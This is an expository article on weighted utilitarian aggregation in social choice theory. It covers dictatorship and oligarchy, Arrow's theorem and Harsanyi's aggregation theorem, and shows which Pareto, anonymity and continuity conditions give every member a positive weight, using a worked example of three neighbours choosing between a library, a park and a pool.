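# Dictatorship and oligarchy in weighted aggregation rules

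## Weighted sums, dictators, oligarchies and Arrow's theorem

Social choice theory is the study of methods for turning the preferences of several people into a single ranking for the group. One such method, a weighted aggregation rule, uses utilities, which are numbers that express how much each member favors each option. The rule multiplies each member's utility for an option by that member's weight, adds the results across the group, and ranks the options by their totals. With equal weights, this is the classical utilitarian sum, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham. Unequal weights come up in welfare economics, partly because of John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, which Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) interpret as support for a weighted variant of the utilitarian sum.

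If one person holds all the weight, the group's ranking is the same as that person's, and the rule is a dictatorship. If a few people hold all the weight, everyone else's preferences make no difference. Dictators also appear in the best-known result in the field, the impossibility theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published at the start of the 1950s. Arrow showed, without using weights or sums, that with three or more options, every method of combining rankings that satisfies a short list of conditions has a dictator.

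### Utilities and lotteries

A profile is a list that records how each member of a fixed group evaluates a fixed set of options, such as candidates, policies or income distributions. Depending on the setting, each member's entry is either a ranking of the options or a utility function, which assigns a number to each option. A utility function determines a ranking, since options with higher numbers rank higher, but the numbers cannot be recovered from the ranking. For example, utilities of 10, 6 and 0 give the same order as utilities of 10, 1 and 0.

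Economists often obtain the numbers from preferences between lotteries. A person has expected utility preferences if, for some utility function, they rank lotteries by the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities. Suppose a town will build a library, a park or a pool, and Ana's utilities for the three are 10, 6 and 0.

- A coin toss between the library and the pool: ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5.
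- The park for certain: 6.

Ana prefers the park, worth 6, to the coin toss, worth 5. If the chance of the library rises to 60 percent, the lottery is also worth 6 and she is indifferent. The 6 means only that, for Ana, the park lies 60 percent of the way from the pool to the library. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary. If we double all her utilities and add 1, they become 21, 13 and 1. The coin toss is now worth 11 and the park 13, and her preferences stay the same. In general, if u represents a person's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b. Ana's preferences don't single out one of these functions, and this becomes a problem when we add her utilities to another person's.

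### Three people and three options

Write uᵢ(x) for the utility of option x to person i, and wᵢ for that person's weight. The weighted linear rule ranks x at least as high as y exactly when

w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) ≥ w₁u₁(y) + w₂u₂(y) + … + wₙuₙ(y).

d’Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, call this family weighted utilitarianism. They allow zero weights but not negative ones, and at least one weight must be positive. Only the proportions between the weights matter, so they may as well add up to 1.

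Ana has two neighbors, Ben and Cal. Their utilities are:

| | Library | Park | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Cal | 5 | 0 | 10 |

Three sets of weights give these totals:

| Weights (Ana, Ben, Cal) | Library | Park | Pool | Group's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 10 | 6 | 0 | library, park, pool |
| (½, ½, 0) | 6 | 7 | 5 | park, library, pool |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 6.6 | 5.4 | 5 | library, park, pool |

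The library's total in the last row, for instance, is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.6. With weights (1, 0, 0), the totals are Ana's utilities. With (½, ½, 0), the totals depend only on Ana's and Ben's utilities. With (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), everyone's utilities count, but the ranking is the same as under Ana's dictatorship.

Telling those two rules apart requires changing the profile. Suppose Cal's utility for the park rises from 0 to 10. Under the weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the park's total rises to 7.4, which moves it into first place. Under the other two sets of weights, no total changes.

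### Dictators, strong dictators and lexical dictatorships

A dictator, in Arrow's sense, is a person whose strict preference between any two options always becomes the group's, no matter what the other members prefer (Bossert and Weymark, 2004, *Utility in Social Choice*). Ana is not a dictator under the weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). She agrees with the group in the original profile, but once Cal likes parks, the group prefers the park to the library and she does not.

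A person can meet the definition of a dictator without having any power, because the definition only requires the group's preferences to agree with that person's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the example of a committee of three that votes by majority. One member, Zelig, has no opinions of his own and adopts the ranking of whoever sits closest. Whatever Zelig prefers, a second member prefers too, so his side wins every vote. He therefore counts as a dictator, even though he only follows others. The political scientist Aanund Hylland made a related point about rules for a single profile, where a "dictator" may just be someone who happens to be on the winning side every time. The word comes closer to its ordinary meaning when the rule has to cover every possible profile, including those in which everybody else disagrees with the dictator.

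Arrow's definition also doesn't specify what the group prefers when the dictator is indifferent. Suppose that Ana gives the library and the park 10 each, while Ben still prefers the park (8 to 2) and Cal the library (5 to 0). If Ana is a strong dictator, the group is indifferent too. Nebel (2023), in *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities*, calls someone a strong dictator if the group ranks one option at least as high as another exactly when that person's utility is at least as great. Under a lexical dictatorship, ties pass to the next person in a fixed order. With the order Ana, Ben, Cal the group prefers the park, and with the order Ana, Cal, Ben it prefers the library. There is one such rule for each ordering of the members, as d'Aspremont and Gevers note, so a group of three has six. Ana would also be a dictator in Arrow's sense if her ties were broken in another way,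 such as by a vote between Ben and Cal or a preference for the more equal outcome.

A weighted sum with weights (1, 0, 0) makes Ana a strong dictator. No choice of weights yields a lexical dictatorship if utilities can take any value. Ben would need some weight to break Ana's ties, say 0.01 against her 0.99. But if Ana prefers the library to the park by 1 unit and Ben prefers the park to the library by 100, Ana's weighted difference is 0.99 and Ben's is 1, so the group prefers the park. With a smaller positive weight, Ben could still outvote Ana if his difference were larger. So when utilities are unlimited, a weighted linear rule has a dictator only if that person holds all the weight.

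A group can rank options in the same order as one person and still disagree with her about lotteries over them. In the original profile, with weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the group ranks the three buildings in Ana's order. Ana prefers the park (6) to a coin toss between the library and the pool (5). The group prefers the coin toss, which is worth ½ × 6.6 + ½ × 5 = 5.8 to it, while the park is worth 5.4. A dictator on a set of options is a person who decides every comparison within the set, though perhaps not comparisons of lotteries over it.

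### Ruling groups and oligarchies

Writers on the subject use "oligarchy" for two different things. One is a matter of weights. Under (½, ½, 0) Ana and Ben form what may be called a ruling group: outside it every weight is zero. (The membership as a whole always meets this description, so the term is of interest only for smaller groups.)

The other meaning comes from the philosopher Allan Gibbard and involves no weights at all. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* a rule is oligarchic, in Gibbard's sense, if there is a set of people, the oligarchs, with two powers:

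- if all the oligarchs strictly prefer x to y, so does the group;
- if even one oligarch strictly prefers x to y, the group ranks x at least as high as y.

The second power is a veto. By strictly preferring x to y, an oligarch stops the group from strictly preferring y to x.

Ana and Ben, with half the weight each, have the joint power, since the group strictly prefers x to y whenever both of them do. But neither has a veto. Ben prefers the pool to the library, 10 to 2, yet the group ranks the library strictly above the pool, 6 to 5. Ana prefers the library to the park, yet the group ranks the park higher, 7 to 6. In a weighted sum, a strong preference can outweigh a weaker opposing one, whereas a veto works however weak the preference behind it. If Ana and Ben were oligarchs in Gibbard's sense, the group would be indifferent between any two of the three buildings, because they disagree about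 every pair.

The two meanings are nearly the same when the group has only one member. A ruling group of one is a strong dictator, while an oligarchy of one is a dictator in Arrow's sense, which leaves open how society ranks options the dictator is indifferent between. For larger groups the meanings differ, so a proof that a rule is "oligarchic" can mean either that some people have no weight or that some people can block everything. Gibbard's 1969 theorem uses the blocking sense.

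### Pareto conditions, anonymity and independence

Theorists usually do not choose weights directly. They state conditions on the rule and work out which weights are compatible with them. Three of the conditions bear the name of the economist Vilfredo Pareto:

- Pareto indifference: if everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the group.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does the group.
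- Strong Pareto: if nobody prefers y to x, the group ranks x at least as high as y, and strictly higher if someone strictly prefers x.

Every weighted linear rule satisfies Pareto indifference, since two options with equal utilities for everyone have equal totals. It also satisfies weak Pareto if no weight is negative and at least one is positive. Both conditions allow a dictator, because if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the dictator does too, and the group follows. Strong Pareto rules out some dictatorships. Suppose Ana is indifferent between the library and the park, while Ben and Cal both prefer the park. Strong Pareto ranks the park first, but the two options tie under the weights (1, 0, 0), so a strong dictatorship violates the condition. A lexical dictatorship satisfies it because Ben or Cal breaks the tie, so strong Pareto does not exclude every dictatorship.

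Anonymity, which requires the group's ranking to stay the same when members exchange preferences, does exclude them. If Ana and Cal trade utility functions in the original profile, the totals with weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) become 5.1 for the library, 3.6 for the park and 8 for the pool, and the pool moves from last place to first. With equal weights, the totals don't change. A weighted linear rule therefore satisfies anonymity only if its weights are equal, at least if every profile is possible. Anyone who has a reason for unequal weights, such as one member having more at stake, has to look for a milder safeguard.

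Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the group's ranking of x and y to depend only on the members' preferences between x and y, or on their utilities for x and y. The Borda count, a voting method from the eighteenth century, violates this condition. With four candidates, each voter gives four points to the best, three to the next, then two and one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one voter ranks the candidates A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. B wins with 11 points against 10 for A. If the first voter moves B to the bottom of the list, B drops to 9 points and A wins, even though every voter still ranks A and B in the same order and the only change is in how the first voter ranks B against C and D.

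Weighted sums satisfy independence if the inputs are utilities. Comparing the library with the park requires each person's utilities for those two options, but not for the pool. If the inputs are rankings, independence is a different condition, and Arrow's theorem uses that version.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* begins with an old puzzle about majority voting. Three voters rank three options, A, B and C, such as disarmament, cold war and hot war. One voter ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Arrow asked whether some other method would do better.

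His framework takes a profile of rankings, ties allowed, and assigns to it a preference relation for the group. The theorem, in the form that is now standard, covers a finite group of at least two people and a set of at least three options. No method satisfies all five of these conditions:

- Universal domain: the method gives a result for every logically possible profile of rankings.
- Ordering: the result is always a ranking. It is complete, which means that it compares every two options, and transitive, which means that if x is at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, then x is at least as high as z.
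- Weak Pareto.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives, as applied to rankings: if every member ranks x and y the same way in two profiles, the group does so too.
- Non-dictatorship: nobody is a dictator.

Universal domain requires a rule to handle many profiles even in a small case. Three options have 13 possible rankings, counting ties, so three people can produce 13³ = 2,197 profiles. The theorem fails with only two options, because majority rule then satisfies all the conditions. With three or more, pairwise majority voting satisfies every condition except ordering.

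Equivalently, a method that satisfies the first four conditions has a dictator. This need not be a strong dictator, because the theorem does not determine how the group ranks two options when the dictator is indifferent between them. Lexical dictatorships, for example, also satisfy the first four conditions.

None of this applies directly to a weighted sum of utilities, because Arrow's inputs are rankings, which do not contain the numbers that the sum needs. Arrow chose this restriction deliberately. He believed that no measurement of utility has any bearing on welfare economics, and that a ranking therefore captures everything about a person's tastes. In the book that followed in 1951, he wrote that adding one person's utility to another's seemed to make no sense.

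The weighted sum in the example depends on the scale of each person's utilities, which Arrow left out. Multiplying all of Ben's utilities by 3 makes the library worth 6 to him, the park 24 and the pool 30. His ranking of the buildings and his preferences between lotteries stay the same, since only the unit has changed. But under the weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the totals are now 7.8 for the library, 10.2 for the park and 11 for the pool, which reverses the group's ranking. In Arrow's framework, the original and rescaled utilities represent the same profile, so a method in his sense can give only one ranking, while the weighted sum gives two.

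Amartya Sen widened the framework in 1970 by replacing the rankings in a profile with utility functions. Arrow's conditions carry over almost word for word; independence now means that the group's ranking of x and y depends only on the members' utilities for x and y. The weighted linear rule with weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) satisfies all five conditions. It works for any utilities, it ranks options by numerical totals and so cannot produce a cycle, and any of the three people can be outvoted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the classical utilitarian sum as a standard example of such an escape from the theorem.

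This escape requires Ben's unit of utility to be comparable with Ana's and Cal's. Someone who doubts that it is may insist on scale invariance, the requirement that the group's ranking not change when one person's utility is expressed in another unit. The rule with weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) violates this requirement, as just shown, but the rule with weights (1, 0, 0) satisfies it, because multiplying Ana's utilities by 3 doesn't change her ranking, and hence doesn't change the group's. So a dictatorship can return even though the inputs are numbers and nobody chose to give one person all the weight. What turns a weighted sum into a dictatorship, and what prevents it?

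## Which conditions give everyone a positive weight

One way to find out what prevents a dictatorship is to start from a theorem about lotteries in Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Harsanyi derived the weighted sum of individual utilities rather than assuming it.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The theorem has three assumptions:

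- Each member has expected utility preferences over lotteries.
- The group has expected utility preferences over the same lotteries.
- Pareto indifference holds for lotteries: if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

Let uᵢ be a utility function whose probability-weighted average represents member i's preferences, and let u be one that does the same for the group. Then there are numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b such that, for every option x,

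u(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b.

The constant b raises or lowers every option equally, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The numbers a₁, …, aₙ are the weights.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, derive the sum in a way that shows why the values are added. Suppose Ana and Ben each receive a piece of fruit. Both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each person's scale gives a banana 1 and a coconut 0. An apple is worth 0.6 to Ana, and a strawberry is worth 0.5 to Ben. On the group's scale, bananas for both are worth 1 and coconuts for both are worth 0. The problem is to find what giving Ana an apple and Ben a strawberry is worth to the group.

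1. Compare two coin tosses. In the joint toss, heads gives Ana the apple and Ben the strawberry, and tails gives both a coconut. In the split toss, heads gives Ana the apple and Ben a coconut, and tails gives Ana a coconut and Ben the strawberry. Ana has an even chance of an apple or a coconut either way, and Ben an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Both are indifferent between the tosses, so the group is too.
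2. The joint toss is worth half the value of "apple and strawberry", because its other half is worth 0. The split toss is worth half of "apple and coconut" plus half of "coconut and strawberry". Doubling both sides, the value of "apple and strawberry" is the sum of the values of the other two.
3. Ana is indifferent between an apple and a 60 percent chance of a banana (with a coconut otherwise). If Ben gets a coconut in any case, he is indifferent as well. So if the group values "banana for Ana, coconut for Ben" at 0.7, it values "apple and coconut" at 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.
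4. If it values "coconut for Ana, banana for Ben" at 0.3, then "coconut and strawberry" is worth 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

The answer is 0.57, which is Ana's 0.6 weighted by 0.7 plus Ben's 0.5 weighted by 0.3 (0.42 + 0.15). Pareto indifference allows the group to exchange the joint toss for the split one, and the weighted sum then follows from expected utility.

The assumption that the group has expected utility preferences is open to dispute. It includes the independence axiom for lotteries, which is unrelated to independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this axiom, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them is better. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that fairness can conflict with the axiom. If there is one banana, and giving it to Ana is as good as giving it to Ben, a group might still prefer to toss a coin, so that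 each has a chance. Under expected utility, the coin toss is no better than giving the banana to either of them. Someone who agrees with Diamond can reject the weighted sum without rejecting any Pareto condition.

### A proof from linear algebra

Harsanyi's proofs had gaps, and other theorists published new proofs from 1979 onwards. Coulhon and Mongin (1989), in *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities*, found a mistake in his 1977 version and gave a short proof that also covers infinitely many options. They trace the theorem to a standard fact of linear algebra, which is enough for a full proof when there are finitely many options.

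We can write each utility function as a list of numbers, one per option. Ana's is (10, 6, 0) for the library, the park and the pool. A lottery is a list of probabilities, also one per option. Its expected utility for a person is the product of the lottery with that person's utilities, which we get by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If d is the difference between two lotteries, a person is indifferent between them exactly when the product of d with that person's utilities is zero.

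The entries of d add up to zero because the probabilities in each lottery add up to 1. Conversely, every list whose entries add up to zero is a multiple of a difference between two lotteries. For example, (−3, 5, −2) is 5 times (0, 1, 0) − (0.6, 0, 0.4), where the first lottery gives the park for certain and the second gives a 60 percent chance of the library and a 40 percent chance of the pool.

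Pareto indifference therefore means that if d has product zero with every member's utilities and with the constant list (1, 1, …, 1), it also has product zero with the group's utilities u. We can write u = v + r, where v is a combination of the members' utilities and the constant list, and r has product zero with all of those lists. This split always exists, and finding it is the same operation as dropping a perpendicular from a point to a plane. By Pareto indifference, r has product zero with u. It also has product zero with v, so its product with itself must be zero. That product is the sum of the squares of r's entries, so every entry is zero. Hence u equals v, a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant.

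For Ana and Ben alone, two equations determine the weights, a for Ana and b for Ben. Suppose the group's utilities are 6 for the library, 7 for the park and 5 for the pool. Comparing the library with the pool gives 10a − 8b = 1, and comparing the park with the pool gives 6a − 2b = 2. The only solution is a = b = ½.

### How the Pareto conditions fix the signs

The proof allows weights to be zero or negative. Suppose the group gives Ana weight 1 and Ben weight −1. The group's utilities are then 8 for the library, −2 for the park and −10 for the pool. Ana and Ben both prefer the park to an even chance of the library or the pool, Ana by 6 to 5 and Ben by 8 to 6. But the group prefers the lottery, which it values at −1, to the park, which it values at −2. This doesn't violate Pareto indifference, which applies only when everyone is indifferent.

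Three comparisons show what the other Pareto conditions add. Each compares the park with a lottery between the library and the pool.

| Chance of the library | Ana's gain from the park | Ben's gain from the park | Group's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | a + 2b |
| 60% | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8b |
| 25% | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5a |

Strong Pareto applies to all three rows. In the 60 percent row, Ana is indifferent and Ben prefers the park, so the group must prefer it too, which requires b to be positive. The 25 percent row shows in the same way that a must be positive.

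Among the rows, weak Pareto applies only to the 50 percent one, because in the others one person is indifferent. But it also applies to chances just below 60 percent. With a 59 percent chance of the library, Ana prefers the park by 0.1 and Ben by 2.72, so 0.1a + 2.72b must be positive. As the chance approaches 60 percent, Ana's gain shrinks towards zero and Ben's doesn't, so b can't be negative. The same argument near 25 percent shows that a can't be negative. The weights can't both be zero, since a + 2b must be positive. Weak Pareto still allows a weight of 1 for Ana and 0 for Ben, so it doesn't rule out Ana's dictatorship.

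The first half of strong Pareto, often called semistrong Pareto, requires the group to rank x at least as high as y if nobody prefers y to x. It rules out negative weights but still allows the group to be indifferent about everything. In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato states the indifference, semistrong and strong versions as parts of a single theorem. These three versions and weak Pareto give the following list.

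| Condition | Weights | Example for Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | any sign | (1, −1) |
| Semistrong Pareto | none negative | (0, 0) |
| Weak Pareto | none negative, at least one positive | (1, 0) |
| Strong Pareto | all positive | (0.99, 0.01) |

Harsanyi's theorem uses only Pareto indifference, though Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that he suggested a strong version in a 1955 footnote. Strong Pareto sets no minimum weight above zero, so one person's weight could be one in a million.

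The derivation for Ana and Ben relied on lotteries about which only one of them cares. Such lotteries don't always exist, but De Meyer and Mongin (1995), in *A note on affine aggregation*, proved the results without them. For each pair of lotteries, they list the change in the group's utility followed by the change in each member's. These lists and their multiples form a flat space through the origin, like a line or a plane. Strong Pareto forbids every list, except the list of zeros, in which the group doesn't gain and no member loses, so the space contains none of these forbidden lists. By a standard theorem on convex sets, some hyperplane contains the space and has all the forbidden lists on one side. Dividing each member's coefficient in the hyperplane's equation by the negative of the group's coefficient gives that member's weight, which is positive.

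Weak Pareto needs an extra assumption, which De Meyer and Mongin call minimum agreement, that everyone strictly ranks at least one pair of lotteries the same way. They use small examples to show what can happen without it. Suppose a group has two members, one of whom is indifferent about everything. Weak Pareto then never applies, because the two members never both strictly prefer one lottery to another. The group could give the other member a weight of −1, reversing that member's preferences, and still satisfy both weak Pareto and Pareto indifference. Strong Pareto rules this out because it applies whenever someone has a preference that nobody opposes. Weymark (1995) also proved weak Pareto versions of the theorem for more general sets of alternatives than lotteries over finitely many options, in *Further remarks on Harsanyi's social aggregation theorem and the weak Pareto principle*.

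### When the weights are not unique

Suppose two people have identical utility functions and the group has the same function. The weights (1, 0), (½, ½) and (2, −1) all produce that group function, so they rank lotteries identically. Strong Pareto holds, yet (1, 0) gives the second person no weight. Strong Pareto therefore guarantees only that at least one valid set of weights is positive for everyone. Coulhon and Mongin doubted in 1989 that it guaranteed even this in such cases, but De Meyer and Mongin's proof covers them.

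Identical utilities are a special case of affine dependence, which means that one person's utility function is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. With Cal included, the three neighbors are affinely dependent, although no two of them agree. Five times Ana's utility plus five times Ben's plus twice Cal's comes to 70 for each of the three buildings. Adding any multiple of the weights (5, 5, 2) therefore shifts all the totals equally and leaves the group's preferences as they were. Three sets of weights for the same group preferences are:

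| Weights (Ana, Ben, Cal) | Library | Park | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 6.6 | 5.4 | 5 |
| (0.2, 0, 0.08) | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| (0, −0.2, 0) | −0.4 | −1.6 | −2 |

Each row differs from the others by a constant, so all three rank the lotteries over the buildings the same way. Ben's weight is positive in one row, zero in another and negative in the third, where the group's preferences are the reverse of Ben's.

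Even when everyone has a positive weight, the group's preferences can be identical to Ana's. Weights of 1.5 for Ana, 0.5 for Ben and 0.2 for Cal give 17 for the library, 13 for the park and 7 for the pool. These are Ana's utilities plus 7, so the group agrees with her about every lottery. Strong Pareto does not rule this out. Five times Ana's utility plus five times Ben's plus twice Cal's is always 70, so any change of lottery that benefits one neighbor harms another, and the condition never applies to two different lotteries.

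The usual remedy is a condition called independent prospects, which requires that for each member there are two lotteries between which that member has a preference and every other member is indifferent. The member's weight is the group's utility difference between the two lotteries divided by the member's own. The weights are then unique once we have chosen a utility function for each member and for the group. Coulhon and Mongin proved that independent prospects holds exactly when the members' utilities are affinely independent.

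A fourth option is enough to restore uniqueness in the example. Suppose the town can also leave the site empty, which is worth 0 to all three neighbors. Compare these two lotteries:

- The park with probability 10/13 and the pool with probability 3/13.
- The library with probability 6/13 and the empty site with probability 7/13.

Ana values both at 60/13, and Cal values both at 30/13. Ben values the first at 110/13 and the second at 12/13, so the group's preference between them depends only on Ben's weight. Similar pairs exist for Ana and Cal. The new option also distinguishes Ana from a group with weights (1.5, 0.5, 0.2) that imitated her preferences. She is indifferent between the pool and the empty site, but the group prefers the pool by 7 to 0.

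A group of n people needs at least n + 1 options for independent prospects to hold, so a large electorate choosing among a few candidates never has unique weights in this sense. Whether the condition is realistic also depends on what the options are. Fleurbaey and Mongin point out that a closely related assumption is easy to satisfy if people care only about their own consumption, since throwing away one person's goods affects nobody else. If all the goods are public, like the buildings, people's preferences have to be diverse enough, and no two members can have the same preferences.

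Even unique weights depend on the units of utility. If we multiply Ben's utilities by 3, his weight must fall to a third for the group's preferences to stay the same. We could even make all the weights equal 1 just by choosing everyone's units. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, therefore start from Harsanyi's theorem and add conditions to determine the weights. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) contains a similar warning for applied economics, where it is standard to use the average of individuals' utilities as a planner's utility. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't support equal weights, and it couldn't unless the scale of each utility function had a meaning of its own.

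### One set of weights for every profile

Harsanyi's theorem provides weights for a single profile, the preferences that the members actually have, and does not connect them with the weights in any other profile. A procedure could give all the weight to Ana in one profile and all of it to Ben in the next, and the group would satisfy Harsanyi's assumptions each time. Amartya Sen raised this objection in 1986, arguing that a derivation of utilitarianism should produce weights that don't depend on the utility functions they are applied to.

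The objection also applies to anonymity, which requires the ranking to stay the same when Ana and Ben exchange utilities. Stating this requirement involves comparing two profiles, and Harsanyi's theorem has only one. Harsanyi obtained equal weights by imposing a symmetry condition on the formula. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, rejects this step because the formula may change with the profile, so the symmetry could hold only by chance.

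Mongin replies to Sen with Proposition 1, a version of the theorem that covers all profiles at once. The rule takes any profile of expected utility functions over lotteries with at least three underlying options and returns a ranking of the lotteries. Mongin assumes that this ranking always satisfies the expected utility axioms, and that the rule satisfies Pareto indifference and independence of irrelevant alternatives, as applied to utilities. The rule then ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of utilities, using the same weights for every profile, and these weights are unique up to a common positive factor. They are all nonnegative under semistrong Pareto and all positive under strong Pareto.

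The proof begins by showing that only the utility numbers matter. Suppose that lottery x in one profile gives everyone the same utilities as lottery z in another, and that a third lottery, y, gives everyone the same utilities in both. Mongin constructs an intermediate profile in which x and z both have the utilities of x, while y keeps its own. The group ranks x and y there as it did in the first profile, by independence of irrelevant alternatives. It is indifferent between x and z, by Pareto indifference, so it ranks z against y in the same way. By independence again, this is also its ranking of z and y in the second profile. (If the three lotteries lie on one line, so that one of them is a mixture of the other two, the intermediate profile may not exist, and the argument takes a detour through a fourth lottery.)

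We can therefore replace the rule with a ranking of lists of utilities such as (10, 2, 5). This ranking satisfies the expected utility axioms because the group's preferences over lotteries do. Since it covers every possible list of numbers, only a weighted sum plus a constant can represent it in expected utility form. The weights are the same for every profile because the ranking is. Affine dependence within a profile no longer matters, since comparisons from different profiles together determine the weights.

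This separates two rules that coincided in the example with three buildings, where the group copied Ana under both the weights (1.5, 0.5, 0.2) and the weights (1, 0, 0). If Ben's utility for the park rises from 8 to 20, the park's total under the first weights rises from 13 to 19 and overtakes the library's 17. Under the second weights, the library stays first. If Ben has any positive weight, he outweighs Ana in some profile. So with strong Pareto and Mongin's other assumptions, nobody in a group of two or more is a dictator over all profiles.

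d'Aspremont and Mongin, in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, reach a similar result with less variation between profiles. They keep everyone's preferences fixed, as Harsanyi did, but allow the utility functions that represent them to vary in zero point and unit. The group's ranking may depend on the numbers, though only on the numbers. They also assume that the preferences are diverse enough for any three lists of utilities to be attainable, which is a weaker condition than independent prospects. This framework is rich enough to express anonymity. If the ranking of utility lists satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity and the independence axiom for lotteries, the weights are equal. Without anonymity, strong Pareto and the expected utility axioms still make them all positive.

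Mongin shows that if the ranking depends only on utility numbers, the independence axiom for lotteries is equivalent to requiring that the ranking stay the same when we multiply everyone's utilities by the same positive factor and add a separate constant for each person. Differences between utilities are therefore comparable across people. If we also require scale invariance, only dictatorships satisfy strong Pareto (Mongin, Proposition 3).

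Critics have suspected that the theorem is circular, since comparisons between people seem to be both an assumption and a result. The philosopher John Broome traced the hidden assumption to the requirement that the group's ranking be complete. A group that ranks every pair of options must rank even those pairs where one option is better for Ana and the other is better for Ben. Mongin agrees that the theorem assumes some comparison of this kind, and that it derives the specific, utilitarian way of making it. He adds that the assumption also comes from the rule's input, which is utility functions rather than preferences.

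Sen also objected that the weights may not apply to people's well-being. An expected utility function is a convenient way to represent someone's preferences over lotteries, but it need not measure how well off they are. If Ana's expected utilities are positive, their squares rank all lotteries in the same order, but the group's formula is no longer a weighted sum when written in terms of those squares. Sen concluded that Harsanyi had proved "only linearity".

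Fleurbaey and Mongin answer by adding an observer who ranks options without risk by the sum of everyone's welfare, as classical utilitarians do. They assume that this observer can extend the ranking to lotteries while satisfying Harsanyi's conditions. Given some technical conditions, the welfare functions in this sum must then be expected utility functions for the members' preferences. Any other observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must rank options by a weighted sum of the same welfare functions. A positive weight is then a weight on someone's welfare, although the argument doesn't show that the weights are equal. The argument also depends on the extension to lotteries, which a utilitarian who doubts expected utility could reject.

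### Continuity and lexical dictatorship

Strong Pareto yields positive weights only when combined with continuity, another expected utility axiom. Roughly, continuity means that a small enough change in probabilities cannot reverse a strict preference. So if the library is better than the park and the park is better than the pool, some lottery between the library and the pool is exactly as good as the park.

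A lexical dictatorship violates this axiom. Suppose Ana comes first in the order and Ben second. Ana is indifferent between the park and a lottery with a 60 percent chance of the library and a 40 percent chance of the pool. Ben prefers the park, so the group does too. If the chance of the library rises even slightly above 60 percent, Ana prefers the lottery and Ben's opinion no longer counts. The group switches from a strict preference for the park to a strict preference for the lottery without passing through indifference.

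With weights of 0.99 for Ana and 0.01 for Ben, the group is indifferent when the chance of the library is about 60.3 percent. Unlike a lexical dictatorship, this rule has an interval, between 60 and 60.3 percent, where the group sides with Ben because Ana's preference for the lottery is too weak to outweigh his for the park.

Mongin's Proposition 2 assumes strong Pareto, independence of irrelevant alternatives and the independence axiom for lotteries, but not continuity. There are still weights, none negative and at least one positive, such that the group strictly prefers x to y whenever x has the larger weighted sum. If the sums are equal, the weights don't determine how the group ranks x and y. In the proof, the utility lists that the group ranks at least as high as a list of zeros form a convex set, and so do those it ranks strictly lower. A hyperplane separates the two sets, and its coefficients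 are the weights. Without continuity, lists on the hyperplane can belong to either set.

The lexical dictatorship of Ana, which satisfies strong Pareto, fits this description with weights (1, 0, 0). A ruling group is also compatible with strong Pareto. Suppose the weights are (½, ½, 0) and Cal decides only when the weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's utilities is tied. If nobody loses and someone gains, either the sum rises or only Cal gains, and the whole group prefers the change in both cases.

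Continuity excludes both rules. With it, Mongin's argument again gives everyone a positive weight, and the group is indifferent between options with equal weighted sums. Continuity is a substantive condition here because it prevents the group from giving one person's slightest preference absolute priority over everyone else's strongest ones.

Anonymity also excludes both rules, even if we don't assume continuity. In a group of two people, Ana and Ben, (1, −1) means a utility of 1 for Ana and −1 for Ben.

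1. By anonymity, the group is indifferent between (1, −1) and (−1, 1).
2. Adding 1 to Ana's utility and subtracting 1 from Ben's in both lists doesn't change the ranking, so the group is indifferent between (2, −2) and (0, 0).
3. Halving all the numbers doesn't change the ranking either, so it is indifferent between (1, −1) and (0, 0).

A gain of 1 for Ana exactly offsets a loss of 1 for Ben, so (1, −1) is as good as (0, 0). Under a lexical dictatorship with Ana first, (1, −1) would be strictly better. The independence axiom, in Mongin's equivalent form, permits the changes in steps 2 and 3. Together with anonymity, this axiom implies continuity, so there is no need to assume it separately.

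### When Pareto holds only approximately

A real planner may occasionally go against a unanimous preference. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2026; first posted in 2025) asks how much of Harsanyi's conclusion still holds if such departures are small. He keeps expected utility but weakens semistrong Pareto by a margin ε: if everyone ranks x at least as high as y, the group's utility for x may be at most ε below its utility for y.

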